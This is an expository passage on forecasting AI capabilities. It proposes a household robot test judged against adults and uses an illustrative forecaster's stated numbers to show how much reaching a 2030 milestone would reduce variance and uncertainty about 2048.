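The household test measures performance instead of "understanding". An independent panel would choose the tasks and reveal them on the day. Some should require hearing, touch or smell, such as finding a dripping pipe or deciding whether milk has gone off. GESDA compares AI with humans and describes it as understanding its surroundings, so a direct comparison in unfamiliar surroundings is a fair interpretation, though a philosopher could reasonably deny that a robot that passes understands anything.

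Someone also has to run the tests. GESDA could commit to commissioning them or name an institution that will. The rules should cancel a question if no test takes place, because otherwise "no" could mean either that AI failed or that nobody checked.

### How much a milestone would reveal

Suppose a workshop participant gives robots a 50% chance of matching adults in the household test by 2048 and a 40% chance of reaching the 2030 milestone. She would raise her 2048 forecast to 80% if they reach the milestone and lower it to 30% if they don't. These invented numbers are consistent, because 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5.

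The variance of a yes-or-no event with probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is also the Brier score an honest forecaster expects. It is 0.25 for her forecast today. After 2030 it will be 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 if the robots reach the milestone and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 if they don't. On average she can expect

0.4 × 0.16 + 0.6 × 0.21 = 0.19.

The milestone would therefore remove 24% of the variance. Measured by entropy, it would remove about 18% of her uncertainty, nearly three times as much as the best question McCaslin and colleagues found. Real milestones may well be less informative than this one.

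The reduction in variance has a simple formula:

reduction = c(1 − c)(u₁ − u₀)² = 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5² = 0.06.

Because the formula squares the gap between the two conditional forecasts, a milestone that would barely change her forecast reduces the variance very little. If her forecasts were 60% with the milestone and 43% without it, the variance would fall only to 0.243. The reduction is also small for a milestone she is almost sure will be reached, even if missing it would change her forecast a lot. With a 95% chance of reaching the milestone and the original gap of 50 points, the reduction would be only 0.012.

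GESDA could ask the same participants again in 2031. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a similar follow-up for their own questions, to see whether forecasters change their views as they expected. If the robots reach the milestone and this participant still says 50%, she should be able to name something else she has learned since. If she can't, her conditional forecasts did not accurately describe what would change her mind.
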